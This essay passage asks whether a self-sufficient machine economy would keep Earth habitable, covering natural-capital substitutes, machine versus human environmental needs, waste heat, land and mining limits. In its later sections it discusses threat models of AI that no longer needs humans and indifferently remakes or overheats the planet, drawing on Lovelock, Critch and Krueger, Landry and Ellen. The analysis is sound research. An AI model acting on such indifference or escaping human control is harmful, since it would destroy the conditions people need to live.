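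Food is the hardest part to scale up. Indoor farms already sell lettuce and herbs grown with very little land or water. Senthold Asseng and colleagues calculated in 2020 that a ten-storey indoor wheat farm could yield between 220 and 600 times the world average per hectare of ground. But they didn't expect it to compete with ordinary farms at current prices, mainly because replacing sunlight with lamps is very expensive. Several large indoor growers have since gone bankrupt while selling salad, which contains hardly any calories.

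By a rough calculation, growing food indoors for eight billion people would take more than ten times the electricity that the world now generates. A person needs about 2,500 kilocalories a day, or 2.9 kilowatt-hours. If 2 percent of the electricity in an indoor farm ended up as edible energy, which is optimistic for grain, each person's food would take about 145 kilowatt-hours a day. An economy with vastly more energy could supply that much, but somebody would have to want to use it to feed people.

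### Replacing one service at a time

Replacing a single service is much easier. In the 1990s, American law required New York City to filter the water from its reservoirs unless it could prove the supply was safe. A filtration plant would have cost $6 to $8 billion, plus about $300 million a year to run. The city instead committed around $1.5 billion to protecting the hills and forests that drain into the Catskill and Delaware reservoirs. It bought land, improved sewage works and paid farmers to keep manure out of streams. Those reservoirs still supply about 90 percent of the city's water without filtration.

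Much of the money went on sewage works and septic tanks, which are produced capital, and the city later built a plant of about $1.6 billion to disinfect the water with ultraviolet light. Conservationists therefore aren't quite right to present this as a victory of nature over machines. *Substitutability of natural and human capitals* (Rieb, Robinson and Bennett, 2023) also points out that the two kinds of capital can help each other. In one case it cites, trees along a river cooled the water, which made a treatment plant work better and let it skip some expensive extra steps.

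The important point for a future economy is that New York could have built the plant. It protected the forest because the forest was cheaper. If robots could build and run filtration plants for a tenth of the price, the same calculation would favour the plant, and the city would lose that particular reason to look after the hills. (The hills also store carbon and shelter wildlife, but the water budget doesn't pay for that.)

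People have also replaced insect pollination with hand labor. Vanilla growers outside the plant's native range in Mexico and Central America have pollinated the flowers by hand since the 1840s, because no local insect does it reliably. In parts of Sichuan, China, apple and pear growers climb their trees and pollinate the blossoms with feather brushes. They began partly because wild insects were lacking and partly because they sprayed so much insecticide that beekeepers refused to bring hives. One worker can pollinate perhaps five to ten trees a day. The fruit sets well, but as wages rose, many growers gave up the practice or changed crops.

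In greenhouse tomato growing, natural capital replaced a machine. Tomato flowers release their pollen when shaken, and growers used to have workers do this with electric vibrating wands. In the late 1980s companies began to sell boxes of live bumblebees, which do the same job for less, and growers soon gave up the wands. Firms now offer robots that travel between the rows and shake the flowers with puffs of air. Whether growers replace the bees with robots will depend mostly on price.

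### When nobody builds the replacement

A substitute can also exist for years without anyone using it. Farmers in India used to leave dead cattle in the open for the country's vultures, which may have numbered more than 50 million and can strip a cow to the bone in about 40 minutes. In the 1990s, after the patent on the painkiller diclofenac expired, farmers began giving it to their cattle. Vultures that ate the carcasses of treated cattle died of kidney failure, and the vulture population fell by more than 95 percent within a few years. Uneaten carcasses rotted, contaminated water and fed growing numbers of dogs and rats, which spread rabies and other diseases.

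*The Social Costs of Keystone Species Collapse* (Frank and Sudarshan, 2024) estimates how many people died because the vultures disappeared. It compares districts whose habitat suited vultures with districts that had never suited them, before and after the birds disappeared. If death rates in the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, any gap that opened up afterwards is the effect of losing the vultures. Human death rates in the districts that suited vultures rose by 4.7 percent relative to the others, or about 104,000 extra deaths a year in a population of 430 million.

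The method's weakness is that it uses habitat as a proxy for vulture numbers, because old bird counts are scarce. Something else that went wrong in the same districts at the same time could explain the result. To check this, Frank and Sudarshan looked separately at places with both vulture habitat and many livestock, where the effect should have been strongest, and still found the effect.

People had the means to replace the vultures throughout, but mostly did not use them. Farmers could have buried their dead cattle deep in the ground, or towns could have bought incinerators. Burial is work for the farmer, while the harm from dumping a carcass in a river falls on everyone downstream, so few farmers buried their cattle. Incinerators are expensive, and someone has to bring the carcasses to them. In 2020, more than twenty years after the vultures vanished, India's pollution control board could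 point to one carcass-processing plant in Delhi and an incinerator still being installed in Chandigarh.

Frank and Sudarshan put the damage at $69.4 billion a year, almost none of it lost output. They multiplied the number of extra deaths by $665,000, an estimate of the value Indians place on avoiding one death. Because the harm was to people, a machine economy that didn't need healthy workers or customers might record no loss.

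In another study, Frank looked at American counties where a fungal disease had killed most of the bats. Bats eat crop pests, and farmers made up for the loss by using about 31 percent more insecticide. Infant deaths in those counties rose by about 8 percent. The farmers paid to replace only the bats' pest control, and the insecticide they used harmed people.

### How long a replacement lasts

Even a replacement that people use may not last as long as what it replaced. Rieb and colleagues built a simple simulation in which natural and produced capital jointly supply a service and both change over time. A seawall and an oyster reef might protect a coastal town equally well this year, but the seawall will decay unless someone repairs it, while the reef maintains itself as long as conditions suit oysters. If we compared only this year's protection, we would wrongly conclude that they are perfect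 substitutes.

Rieb and colleagues' main example is a farmer who needs pollination and can either rent honeybee hives or restore habitat for wild insects. In the first year, hives provide more pollination for the money, so a farmer who ignored later years would spend everything on hives. But wild populations grow in restored habitat, and honeybees may compete with them for food. When the researchers assumed strong competition and ran the model for ten years, adding hives to a farm with plenty of wild insects reduced total pollination. If the farm in the model already relied on hives, restoring habitat did almost nothing until the amount restored passed a threshold.

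Rieb and colleagues don't offer this as a forecast, and biologists disagree about how much honeybees harm wild pollinators. Their model excludes sudden collapses and assumes that the farmer can always buy supplies from elsewhere, which holds for a farm but not for a planet. These limits don't change the general point that a substitute can do the same job now without being able to take it over permanently.

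But automation might weaken this argument for nature. Living things have an advantage over machines largely because they repair and reproduce themselves without anyone paying for it. If robots could repair and build other robots with little human help, they could maintain a seawall much as a reef maintains itself, as long as whoever controlled them still wanted the seawall.

### Physical limits

In *On the Practical Limits to Substitution*, the physicist Robert Ayres (2005) asks whether some replacements are impossible however good the engineers are. He thinks Daly and other pessimists are wrong to infer from the laws of thermodynamics that civilization must decline as it uses up its best ores and fuels. With enough energy from the sun, people can keep recycling scarce metals. But he also rejects Solow's argument at the other extreme, because its mathematics doesn't account for what real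 materials can do.

Ayres proposed a test involving a barren planet of the right size, at the right distance from its star, with only sunlight, water and ordinary rock. If produced capital could replace all natural capital, people should be able to learn within 200 years to make such a planet liveable. Ayres said they could not. The Earth's oxygen took hundreds of millions of years to build up, and without plants people would have to make their own oxygen and live under domes. They would need a complicated diet that no factory could produce from minerals. They would also have to design a stable global ecosystem, which he considered far beyond anyone's ability for decades at least.

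Ayres's strongest claim is that only photosynthetic organisms can break down carbon dioxide and build the carbon into the molecules of life. He had searched the chemical engineering literature for an industrial alternative and found none. The claim was too strong even when he made it. Chemists have known since the early 1900s how to make methane from carbon dioxide and hydrogen, and some bacteria build their bodies from carbon dioxide without light. Between 2021 and 2023, a small device on NASA's Perseverance rover made 122 grams of oxygen from carbon dioxide in the Martian air. In 2021, a Chinese team made starch from carbon dioxide and hydrogen using a series of catalysts and enzymes. None of these processes comes close to the scale of a forest, but the obstacle now looks like cost and energy rather than basic chemistry.

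Most of Ayres's other reasons concern the human body's need to breathe, drink, eat and keep warm. His test supports the view that people can't do without a living planet any time soon, but it doesn't show whether machines could. Ayres also names biotechnology and artificial intelligence as two fields in which he could see no ultimate limits to progress.

### What AI could change

All of this evidence comes from economies that exist to serve people, and most of it covers small changes in natural capital. An estimate of σ that fits a 5 percent loss of soil may be badly wrong for an 80 percent loss.

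Technology is the other reason to be careful about projecting these figures forward. AI could make substitutes cheaper, though probably not all to the same degree. Hand pollination is expensive because of wages, so a cheap, dexterous robot would make it much cheaper. Biosphere 2 failed largely for lack of knowledge, and AI systems that could model soils and microbes well might have predicted the problem with the concrete. Indoor wheat is expensive mainly because of electricity. Better crops and lamps would help, but the plants would still need electricity for light. New technology can also create dependence on natural capital, as Cohen and colleagues point out. Solar cells and chips need silicon, and batteries need lithium.

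Cheaper substitutes would help people who had already lost their bees or clean rivers. They would also weaken the case for protecting the bees and rivers that remain, where that case rests on cost, as it did in New York.

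## Which parts of the biosphere would machines need?

The weight on nature in the production function above depends on which of nature's services an economy uses, and machines would use different services than people do.

### Human and machine requirements

The table starts from Critch and Krueger's list of what people need to survive and adds stable weather.

| Condition | People | Machines | What meets the machines' need |
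|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | A constant supply | None for electronics, some for engines and smelters | A stock in the air that photosynthesis built up |
| Fresh water | 2 to 3 litres a day to drink, and far more for crops | Chip plants and some cooling systems | Rain or desalinated seawater |
| Temperature | A wet-bulb temperature below about 35 °C | Coolant at up to 45 °C in the newest AI servers | A climate that living things help to regulate |
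| Food | About 2,500 kilocalories a day | Electricity | Sun, wind, uranium, fossil fuels |
| Air quality | Few poisons | Little dust or corrosive gas | Filters and sealed cases |
| Radiation | Death is likely above about 500 rad in a short time | One AI chip still worked at 15,000 rad | The atmosphere, the magnetic field, shielding |
| Stable weather | Reliable harvests | Intact buildings and power lines | A climate that living things help to regulate |

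A person needs about 550 litres of oxygen a day, according to World After Capital, an online book, but electronics do better without any. ASHRAE (2017), the American society of heating and cooling engineers, lists what computers need from the surrounding air: a suitable temperature and humidity, and not too much dust or corrosive gas. In 2018 Microsoft lowered a steel tube filled with dry nitrogen and holding 864 servers to the seabed off Orkney. Over two years, these servers failed one-eighth as often as servers on land. Microsoft's engineers suspected this was mainly because the tube contained no oxygen to corrode metal and no people to knock components.

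Some machinery uses oxygen. Gas turbines burn fuel in it, and steelmakers blow it through molten iron. But the atmosphere holds about 1.2 million billion tonnes, and burning every known reserve of coal, oil and gas would use up less than 1 percent of that. If all the plants died, the remaining oxygen could supply both machines and people for many thousands of years, but people would starve long before it ran out.

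People and machines differ more in their tolerance of heat. NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* describes AI servers whose cooling liquid can be at 45 °C when it reaches the chips. TechRadar's *Nvidia's latest trick for cooling its data center hardware is... hot water?* reports that the liquid leaves at around 55 °C. At that temperature, it can shed its heat into warm summer air. Air at 40 °C and 75 percent humidity is past the human limit, but the cooler outside the data centre would keep working. Air-cooled computers tolerate slightly less heat. ASHRAE's *Operating temperature of data centers*, a letter from a member of the profession, notes that the society recommends at most 27 °C, while Microsoft has set its Dublin data centre to 35 °C.

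The same cooling system cuts water use from about 2.6 million gallons a year per megawatt to almost nothing. In Business Today's *NVIDIA says its new liquid cooling system can reduce water and energy* (2026), NVIDIA's director of cooling says the design has "zero water consumption", though some climates may still need chillers for about 1 percent of the year. His figure covers water used by the data centre, but not by the power stations that supply it or the factories that make its chips.

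Chip factories need a great deal of water because they repeatedly rinse silicon wafers with water far purer than drinking water. A large factory can use 10 million gallons (38,000 cubic metres) a day. During a severe drought in 2021, Taiwan's government cut off irrigation to about 74,000 hectares of farmland while the chip plants kept running, partly on water from tanker trucks. But the factories don't need living rivers to supply their water, because they could use desalinated seawater. Producing 10 million gallons a day this way would take roughly 5 megawatts of power, and a large chip plant already draws about 100.

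Some pollutants damage computers at concentrations that people can tolerate. A few parts per billion of hydrogen sulphide, which people can breathe all their lives, will slowly corrode silver contacts. According to ASHRAE's *Data centers telecommunications facilities handbook chapter updates*, silver corrosion is a better warning of harmful gases than the copper corrosion engineers used to measure. Carbon monoxide kills people but doesn't damage chips. Air that is clean enough for computers may therefore be unsafe for people, and filtering the air is usually cheaper than keeping the atmosphere clean.

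Radiation harms both people and machines, at different doses. For *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025), Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues fired protons at one of Google's AI chips to see whether it could work in orbit. Its memory became unreliable after 2,000 rad, but everything else still worked at 15,000, the highest dose they tried. The chip also made a silent error about once every 17 rad, which they consider acceptable for answering queries but perhaps not for training new models. Chips that resist radiation better exist, but they are costly and several generations behind (*The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, 2026). On the ground, the atmosphere and the Earth's magnetic field already give machines most of the protection they need.

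Machines, like people, benefit from calm weather. In September 2024, Hurricane Helene flooded Spruce Pine, North Carolina, and stopped work for weeks at the mines that supply most of the very pure quartz chipmakers rely on. A solar storm could be worse for machines than for people, because it can damage power grids without people outdoors feeling anything.

### Dependence through human workers

Today's machines depend on the biosphere mostly through people. Data centres rely on people who maintain their wiring, run power stations, mine quartz and copper, and repair equipment in chip plants, and all of these people need food. If harvests failed badly enough, the power would go off long before the chips wore out. AI Impacts, a research group, estimates that AI chips last about five to seven years, so data centres also need a steady supply of replacements from factories around the world.

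At present, then, anyone who wants AI to keep running has a selfish reason to keep farmland productive and the air breathable. That reason lasts until machines can do without human labour. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after the sudden death of every human. It would have to mine quartz, make chips, build power stations and fix whatever broke, and perhaps also cope with heat and pollution from its own industry.

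Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, thinks AI will more likely than not stop needing humans within ten years. The journalist Timothy Lee gives this less than a 10 percent chance of happening within twenty years, and his median guess is fifty years. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, they trace much of their disagreement to robots. Cotra thinks robots mainly lack intelligence, which is improving fast. Lee thinks they also need better hands, more durability and cheaper repairs, and that chip plants depend on know-how that nobody has written down.

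The Earth's habitability depends as much on how many human workers machines still need as on when they stop needing them. Cotra suggests that a mostly automated economy might need only thousands. Lee guesses tens of millions, though he allows that it could be millions or hundreds of millions. These workers would be scattered across the world, because robots that do 99 percent of a job, such as running a mine in Chile, still need somebody nearby for the rest.

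The number of workers needed greatly affects the cost of the alternative, sealed housing. At Biosphere 2's cost of about $25 million per resident, housing a thousand workers would cost $25 billion, less than the largest technology companies each spend on data centres in a year. Housing ten million would cost $250 trillion, roughly twice what the world economy produces annually. Automation would lower the price, but an economy that needed Lee's millions of workers would probably still find it cheaper to keep the outdoors liveable, while one that needed only Cotra's thousands might find sealed housing cheaper.

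A fully automated economy would no longer need food, drinking water, breathable air, and bearable temperatures for workers at every mine and power line. Its machines would still need electricity, metals, quartz, water for chipmaking, somewhere to shed heat, and ground that doesn't flood. Nearly all of these depend on physical conditions and mineral deposits rather than living things.

Machines would still depend on living things in a few ways. Smelters use charcoal and wood chips, along with coal, to turn quartz into silicon. Aircraft tyres contain natural rubber, and forests keep silt out of the reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams. But plantations could supply the wood and rubber without much else alive around them, and engineers have at least partial substitutes for both. Cotra speculates that AIs might eventually run on microscopic machines, similar to bacteria, that copy themselves from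 common elements such as carbon and oxygen. These might compete with living things for raw materials instead of depending on them.

### Lovelock's argument from a cool planet

That leaves the climate. The English scientist James Lovelock thought machines would need living things to regulate it. He was best known for the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that living things and their surroundings together form a system that keeps the Earth fit for life. In *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020), adapted from his book *Novacene*, Lovelock predicts that "cyborgs", by which he means self-sufficient beings made of engineered materials, will soon become far more intelligent than people. He thinks people needn't be afraid of them, because "Gaia will keep the peace." His argument runs roughly as follows:

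1. Machines need a cool planet.
2. Living things keep the planet cool.
3. Machines will therefore protect living things, including people, in their own interest.

Machines need a planet cooler than Venus, where the surface is about 465 °C and the longest-lasting lander so far survived roughly two hours. Lovelock feared that an Earth at 47 °C would slide irreversibly towards a Venus-like state, according to *What Can We Learn from James Lovelock's latest book Novacene*. Most climate scientists think that burning fossil fuels couldn't push Earth that far.

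Machines could operate on a planet much too hot for people. If the Earth's average surface temperature rose from about 15 °C today to 30 °C, large parts of the tropics would be deadly outdoors for at least some of the year. Solar panels would lose only about 5 percent of their output, and servers with 45 °C coolant could still run in most places. Cold would be even less of a problem for machines. An ice age would make data centres easier to cool, except in places buried by ice.

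Lovelock was right that living things cool the planet, and they do so over two very different timescales. Plants and soils hold more than twice as much carbon as the air. If all the plants died and rotted along with the organic matter in soils, the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere might roughly double within a few centuries and warm the Earth by about 3 °C. That would be terrible for any surviving people but probably manageable for machines.

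The larger effect is much slower. Plants and soil microbes speed up the chemical weathering of rock, which removes carbon dioxide from the air. In 1989, David Schwartzman and Tyler Volk calculated that a lifeless Earth would end up 15 to 45 °C hotter, depending on how much living things speed up weathering. This warming would take hundreds of thousands of years or more. The Sun is also getting brighter, by about 1 percent every 100 million years. Even an economy that planned a thousand years ahead would have little reason to act on either change.

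By then machines might not need plants to do the cooling. In *James Lovelock*, a BBC Science Focus interview from around his 100th birthday, Lovelock acknowledged that his cyborgs might put up mirrors to reflect sunlight, and that such projects would be well within their capability. Reflecting about 2 percent of sunlight would offset the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, or nearly 200 million years of solar brightening. Mount Pinatubo's eruption in 1991 cooled the world in a similar way, throwing up enough reflective haze to lower temperatures by about half a degree for a year or two. The mirrors would need upkeep, but robots could provide it. Mirrors might also keep the Earth cool enough for people, but people would still need plants for food.

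The claim that machines would protect people is the weakest part of the argument. Forests and plankton cool the planet, while humans are currently warming it. Lovelock answered in the interview that humans contribute intelligence rather than metabolism. That is hard to reconcile with his expectation that cyborgs will think about 10,000 times faster than people, since intelligence would then be what they least need from us. He also imagined cyborg scientists exhibiting "collections of live humans", much as Kew Gardens in London displays plants, but they could keep such collections without keeping the Earth habitable for humans.

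Lovelock wrote only that machines would need people and the organic world "initially at least", and he hoped for a peaceful human retirement during the first stage of the transition. *Novacene* also considers that machines might leave the Earth, or replace plants with electronic light collectors and so reduce the oxygen in the air. His conclusion is plausible for an early period, but mostly because early machines would still need human workers, a reason he didn't stress.

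### Would machines remake the planet?

The common interest Lovelock describes covers only temperature, but people need all the conditions in the table at once. Critch and Krueger build their Human Fragility Argument on this difference. It concerns "prepotent" AI, which they define as technology that would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has and that no group of humans could stop. They argue that most possible future states of the Earth would kill us, so deploying such technology without any effort to make it safe would probably lead to one of them. Nobody has a rigorous theory of how much effort would be enough.

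The argument requires only that some change, such as warming or the spread of a poison, continue in one direction for long enough without anyone correcting it. It doesn't require the economy to arrive at a random future state, which an economy that grows out of today's Earth wouldn't do. Critch and Krueger mention research on organizations that have run hazardous systems for decades without an accident, but people would need the correction to work for as long as the machines existed.

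Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* includes a story about a "production web" of automated companies that no longer need human customers. They gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as arable land, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen. The loss of land and water is plausible, since Taiwan has already prioritized chipmaking over farming for a season. The loss of oxygen is much less plausible because the atmosphere holds so much of it.

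The philosopher Forrest Landry goes further and argues that machines would inevitably change the environment to suit their needs instead of ours. Remmelt Ellen sets out the reasoning in *The convergent dynamic we missed*. A self-sufficient AI consists of parts that wear out, so it must keep making new ones, which will vary. Parts whose side effects happen to help produce more parts like them will become more common. Over time, this selection changes the surroundings to suit hardware, even if no machine plans or wants it. Hardware and human bodies need mostly different conditions, and no control system can catch all the side effects, so people die out. Landry estimates that this would take less than 500 years.

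Like Landry and Ellen, Lovelock expected machines to evolve by Darwinian selection, but he reached nearly the opposite conclusion because he thought they would depend on living things for cooling. Landry and Ellen think machines would depend on almost nothing that humans depend on.

Landry and Ellen's argument conflates the conditions machines can tolerate with the conditions they need. Ellen writes that hardware would be "robust over, and need" a much wider range of temperatures than people can bear, but a server that can run in 40 °C air gains nothing from making the air that hot. The table shows many differences in what people and machines can tolerate, but few cases where machines would benefit from outdoor conditions that kill people.

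When machines need deadly conditions, they can create them in an enclosed space, which takes far less work than changing the whole planet. Silicon melts at 1,414 °C, and chipmakers reach that temperature in a furnace inside an ordinary building. Microsoft protected servers by sealing them in a steel tube filled with dry nitrogen. Removing the atmosphere's oxygen would protect them in the same way, but there are 1.2 million billion tonnes of it. Machines could also put some of their industry in space, where there is no biosphere to damage.

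Ellen could fairly reply that selection works on side effects whether or not anyone chooses them, but it favours a part only if the side effect helps that part more than it helps the part's competitors. A machine that slowly made the whole atmosphere drier and less corrosive would help every other machine equally, and it alone would use resources to do so. So it's hard to see how selection would drive such a global change.

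Another objection, from a commenter on Ellen's essay, is that a capable AI could have many copies of itself check each other and shut down any that had changed. Ellen answered that methods for correcting flipped bits don't carry over to the messier effects of a whole industry. That is probably true, but it shows only that control would be difficult, not that it must fail. Ellen's reasons for the 500-year figure, such as the speed at which factories can copy hardware, explain why machines might change faster than animals evolve, but they don't yield a number of years.

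A related essay, *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, argues that a barrier between the machines' territory and ours would have to hold perfectly forever, because a single pinhole would let self-copying machines through. This assumes that nobody could repair a breach. Conservationists have cleared rats and other invasive species from hundreds of islands that the sea had once protected. Machines more capable than the people hunting them would be much harder to clear, so people would probably need other machines to do it.

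Because machines' needs differ from ours, they have one less reason to be careful with the planet, though that alone doesn't give them a reason to remake all of it. A factory that dumps waste in a river saves the cost of treating it, and competition can favour that saving even if no machine benefits from a poisoned river. People have already warmed the Earth without wanting it warmer. Machines could do similar damage through mining and pollution or, if they used enough energy, through waste heat alone.

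## How could machine growth make the Earth uninhabitable?

A data centre that draws a gigawatt turns nearly all of it into heat, which is enough to warm a river but far too little to noticeably warm the planet. Two million such data centres would warm the Earth about as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, even if their operators were no more careless than the operator of the first. A machine economy that is indifferent to people's surroundings does little harm while it is small, so the danger depends on how far and how fast it grows.

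### How fast could a machine economy grow?

The world's physical output now takes decades to double, largely because factories can't produce the workers that new factories need. Robots that could build more robots would remove this limit. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes three stages of growth that might follow.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers, for example by watching through sensors they wear and telling them what to do next. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that output would rise roughly tenfold, because workers would be about twice as productive, firms would be about three times better run, and twice as many people would do manual work. The last factor looks too high for the world as a whole, where most people already work with their hands.

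In the second stage, robot factories run without people. In 2022, American manufacturers added value equal to about half the value of the buildings and equipment they used, so factories that made only more factories would double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI would cut this to about one year, though they end their appendix with a more cautious estimate of "a few years".

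The third stage is nanotechnology, which here means very small machines that can build almost anything, including copies of themselves. Davidson and Hadshar suggest their numbers might double in days or weeks, since fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. This shows that fast copying is physically possible, but flies and rats grow by eating ready-made food, which a machine building itself out of rock wouldn't have.

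In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, gets a similar speed for robot factories from better data. He took US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, replaced the workers with robots and chips, and calculated how fast the whole system could grow if it reinvested everything. Output would double about once a year, or closer to every two years without fossil fuels. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a more detailed calculation of the same kind, gives a doubling time of 1.2 years after allowing for construction delays and costlier mining, and 2.2 years if people also consume part of the output.

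These figures may be too high for several reasons. Robots can't make ore, and the best deposits will run out. Binder answers that mining is only about 1 percent of output, so even a large rise in its cost would barely slow growth. Some jobs may be hard to automate, but if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. Energy is a harder limit for the fastest scenarios. Today's solar panels take roughly a year to generate the energy used to make them, so a solar-powered economy couldn't double every few weeks without far better panels.

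Other critics think the figures are too low. They argue that evolution didn't select for the fastest possible reproduction, so the rate at which flies reproduce isn't an upper limit for machines, and that a very capable AI might go straight to nanotechnology without building many robots first.

All these calculations assume full automation, which may not happen. Energy use might also grow more slowly than output. In Binder's simulation of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. If all energy use followed that path and then kept doubling every two years, it would reach a hundred times today's level in about 15 years.

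### Waste heat

People use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts (20 × 10^12 watts), and nearly all of it ends up as heat, even when it does useful work first. Spread over the Earth's surface of 5.1 × 10^14 square metres, that heat averages about 0.04 watts per square metre. A hundredfold rise in energy use would bring the average to about 4 watts per square metre, close to the effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. That rise would take about 48 years at 10 percent growth a year, or less than seven years if energy use doubled every year.

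Balbi and Lingam (2025), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, use a simple model to convert this heat into warming. At a steady temperature, the Earth gives off as much energy as it takes in. If machines add heat, the surface warms until it radiates the extra energy away. The energy it radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, which gives

ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + 4Q / (S(1 − A)))^(1/4) − 1]

- ΔT is the warming.
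- T₀ is the average surface temperature without the added heat, 288 kelvin or about 15 °C.
- Q is the waste heat in watts per square metre.
- S is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere, 1,360 watts per square metre.
- A is the share of sunlight that the Earth reflects, about 0.3.

With Q at 4, the warming is about 1.2 °C before climate feedbacks. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting ice uncovers darker ground that absorbs more sunlight. With feedbacks, the usual best estimate of the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide is about 3 °C, and the same amount of waste heat should have a broadly similar effect.

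The table applies the formula to larger increases. The effects come from studies that Balbi and Lingam cite, and the years are counted from today's level of energy use.

| Energy use compared with today | Warming without feedbacks | Possible effect | Years at 1% growth | Years at 10% growth | Years if it doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 1.2 °C | Similar to doubling carbon dioxide | 460 | 48 | 6.6 |
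| 500 times | 6 °C | Worldwide collapse of biodiversity | 620 | 65 | 9 |
| 1,100 times | 12 °C | Heat makes large regions uninhabitable | 700 | 73 | 10 |
| 4,400 times | 42 °C | The planet starts losing its water to space | 840 | 88 | 12 |

Balbi and Lingam conclude that energy growth of about 1 percent a year would make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years. They count from the start of exponential growth, which for humanity was around 1800, when people used about a thirtieth as much energy as now. Wasting less energy would only delay this. Cutting the heat by nine-tenths would add about 230 years at 1 percent growth, but little more than three years if energy use doubled every year.

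Their model is crude, since it treats the planet as a single point, but its results were fairly close to those of a detailed climate simulation of waste heat over the United States and western Europe. The assumption that growth continues whatever damage it does is weaker. People would presumably notice the heat and slow growth, or block some sunlight to compensate. Machines that could work at much higher temperatures would have less reason to do either.

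Another paper, *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026), puts the limit at the point where waste heat brings the surface to 100 °C. People would die long before then, so this limit is useless as a standard for human survival. But by Balbi and Lingam's formula, an economy that doubled its energy use every year would go from 6 °C of warming to a surface temperature of 100 °C in less than five years.

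Actual temperatures would lag behind, because the oceans take years to decades to warm. In a fast-growing economy, machines might already be giving off enough heat for several more degrees of warming by the time temperatures had risen 1 °C. This warming would at least be easier to reverse than warming from carbon dioxide, which stays in the air for centuries, because machines stop producing waste heat as soon as they are switched off.

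### Why the source of energy matters

Fission, fusion and fossil fuels add new heat, since they release energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. Power beamed down from space does too, because it brings in sunlight that would have missed the Earth. Wind turbines add almost no heat, as the wind's energy would have turned into heat anyway.

Solar panels add heat only where they absorb more sunlight than the surface did before. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) calls solar power "thermodynamically safe", but this is true only over surfaces that are already dark, such as the sea. Pale desert sand reflects about 35 percent of sunlight and a panel perhaps 10 percent, so a panel on that sand adds about 25 percent of the incoming sunlight to the Earth's heat. It turns only about 20 percent of the incoming sunlight into electricity, so the added heat is about 1.25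 times the electricity. A fusion plant would probably add about twice as much heat for the same electricity, because a typical thermal power station turns only 35 to 40 percent of its heat into electricity.

Balbi and Lingam get a much lower figure for solar panels, with new heat equal to at most about 30 percent of the energy supplied. They assume panels that turn all sunlight into usable energy, so real panels could approach this figure only by becoming much more efficient.

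### Which limits would come first?

If machines burned fossil fuels, greenhouse gases would do serious harm long before waste heat did. These gases already trap about 2.7 watts per square metre, almost 70 times as much as today's waste heat. In 2015, Xiaochun Zhang and Ken Caldeira calculated that the carbon dioxide from burning a fossil fuel traps more heat within two months than the burning gave off. By a rough calculation, carbon dioxide would reach twice its pre-industrial level in about 20 years if emissions grew by 10 percent a year, and in little more than five years if they doubled every year.

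An indifferent machine economy would also have a reason to burn these fuels, because they allow the fastest growth. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that output would double in about 11 months on fossil fuels, 17 on nuclear power and 18 on solar panels with batteries, not counting construction delays. Growing the economy fourfold would use up most of the oil, but coal would last far longer. Cheaper solar panels could make solar the fastest option, and machines would then give up coal to grow faster, not to protect the climate.

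If the energy is solar, the next problem is land. Parrack and Moorhouse estimate in *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) that powering 100 gigawatts of data centres from sunlight would take 5,000 to 10,000 square kilometres. At that rate, supplying the 20 terawatts the world uses today would take 1 to 2 million square kilometres. Ten times as much energy would take 10 to 20 million, about the area of all the world's cropland. A hundred times as much would take 100 to 200 million, and the Earth has only about 150 million square kilometres of land.

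Solar panels would probably fill deserts first, and some could float at sea. But if an economy doubled its energy use every year, its panels would spread from a tenth of the Earth's land to all of it in a little over three years. People could lose their farmland while outdoor temperatures were still comfortable.

Davidson and Hadshar assume that robots could use up to 5 percent of the sunlight hitting the Earth, or about 10^16 watts, before energy limited their numbers. This is 500 times what people use now. Today's solar farms would have to cover the entire planet, including the oceans, to supply that much. Fusion could supply it from much less land, but its heat would warm the Earth by about 6 °C or more, before counting climate feedbacks. So machines could make the planet uninhabitable without coming near a physical limit on their own growth.

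Fresh water would run short in some places much sooner than worldwide, and the people most at risk live in dry regions where farms and chip plants draw on the same river. If machines used a hundred times today's energy and got rid of all the heat by evaporating water, as many data centres do now, they would consume around 20,000 cubic kilometres of water a year, roughly half the flow of all the world's rivers. Sealed cooling systems like NVIDIA's would avoid most of this loss.

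Mining would be harder to replace. Mines now produce roughly 10 billion tonnes a year of tailings, the finely ground waste from processing ore. A hundred times as much would cover all the Earth's land about 4 millimetres deep every year. Poorer ores also leave more waste per tonne of metal. Recycling would help, but a fast-growing economy needs far more metal than it scraps. Rising costs would not stop the mining either. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc would come to need two to three times as much equipment for the same output, but that this would have almost no effect on overall growth.

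Toxic waste is hard to place in this ranking because small amounts of some substances can poison many people. It could become dangerous before any of the other limits is reached, but nobody can estimate when without knowing what the machines would make.

Of the ways machine growth could make the Earth uninhabitable, oxygen depletion would take by far the longest. Burning fossil fuels uses up roughly 40 billion tonnes of oxygen a year, and at that rate the oxygen in the air would last 30,000 years. It would take about 8,500 years to fall from 21 percent of the air to 15 percent, where people would struggle to think and work. Burning fuel a hundred times faster would exhaust the known reserves long before the 85 years needed to reach that level.

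### Would moving into space relieve the Earth?

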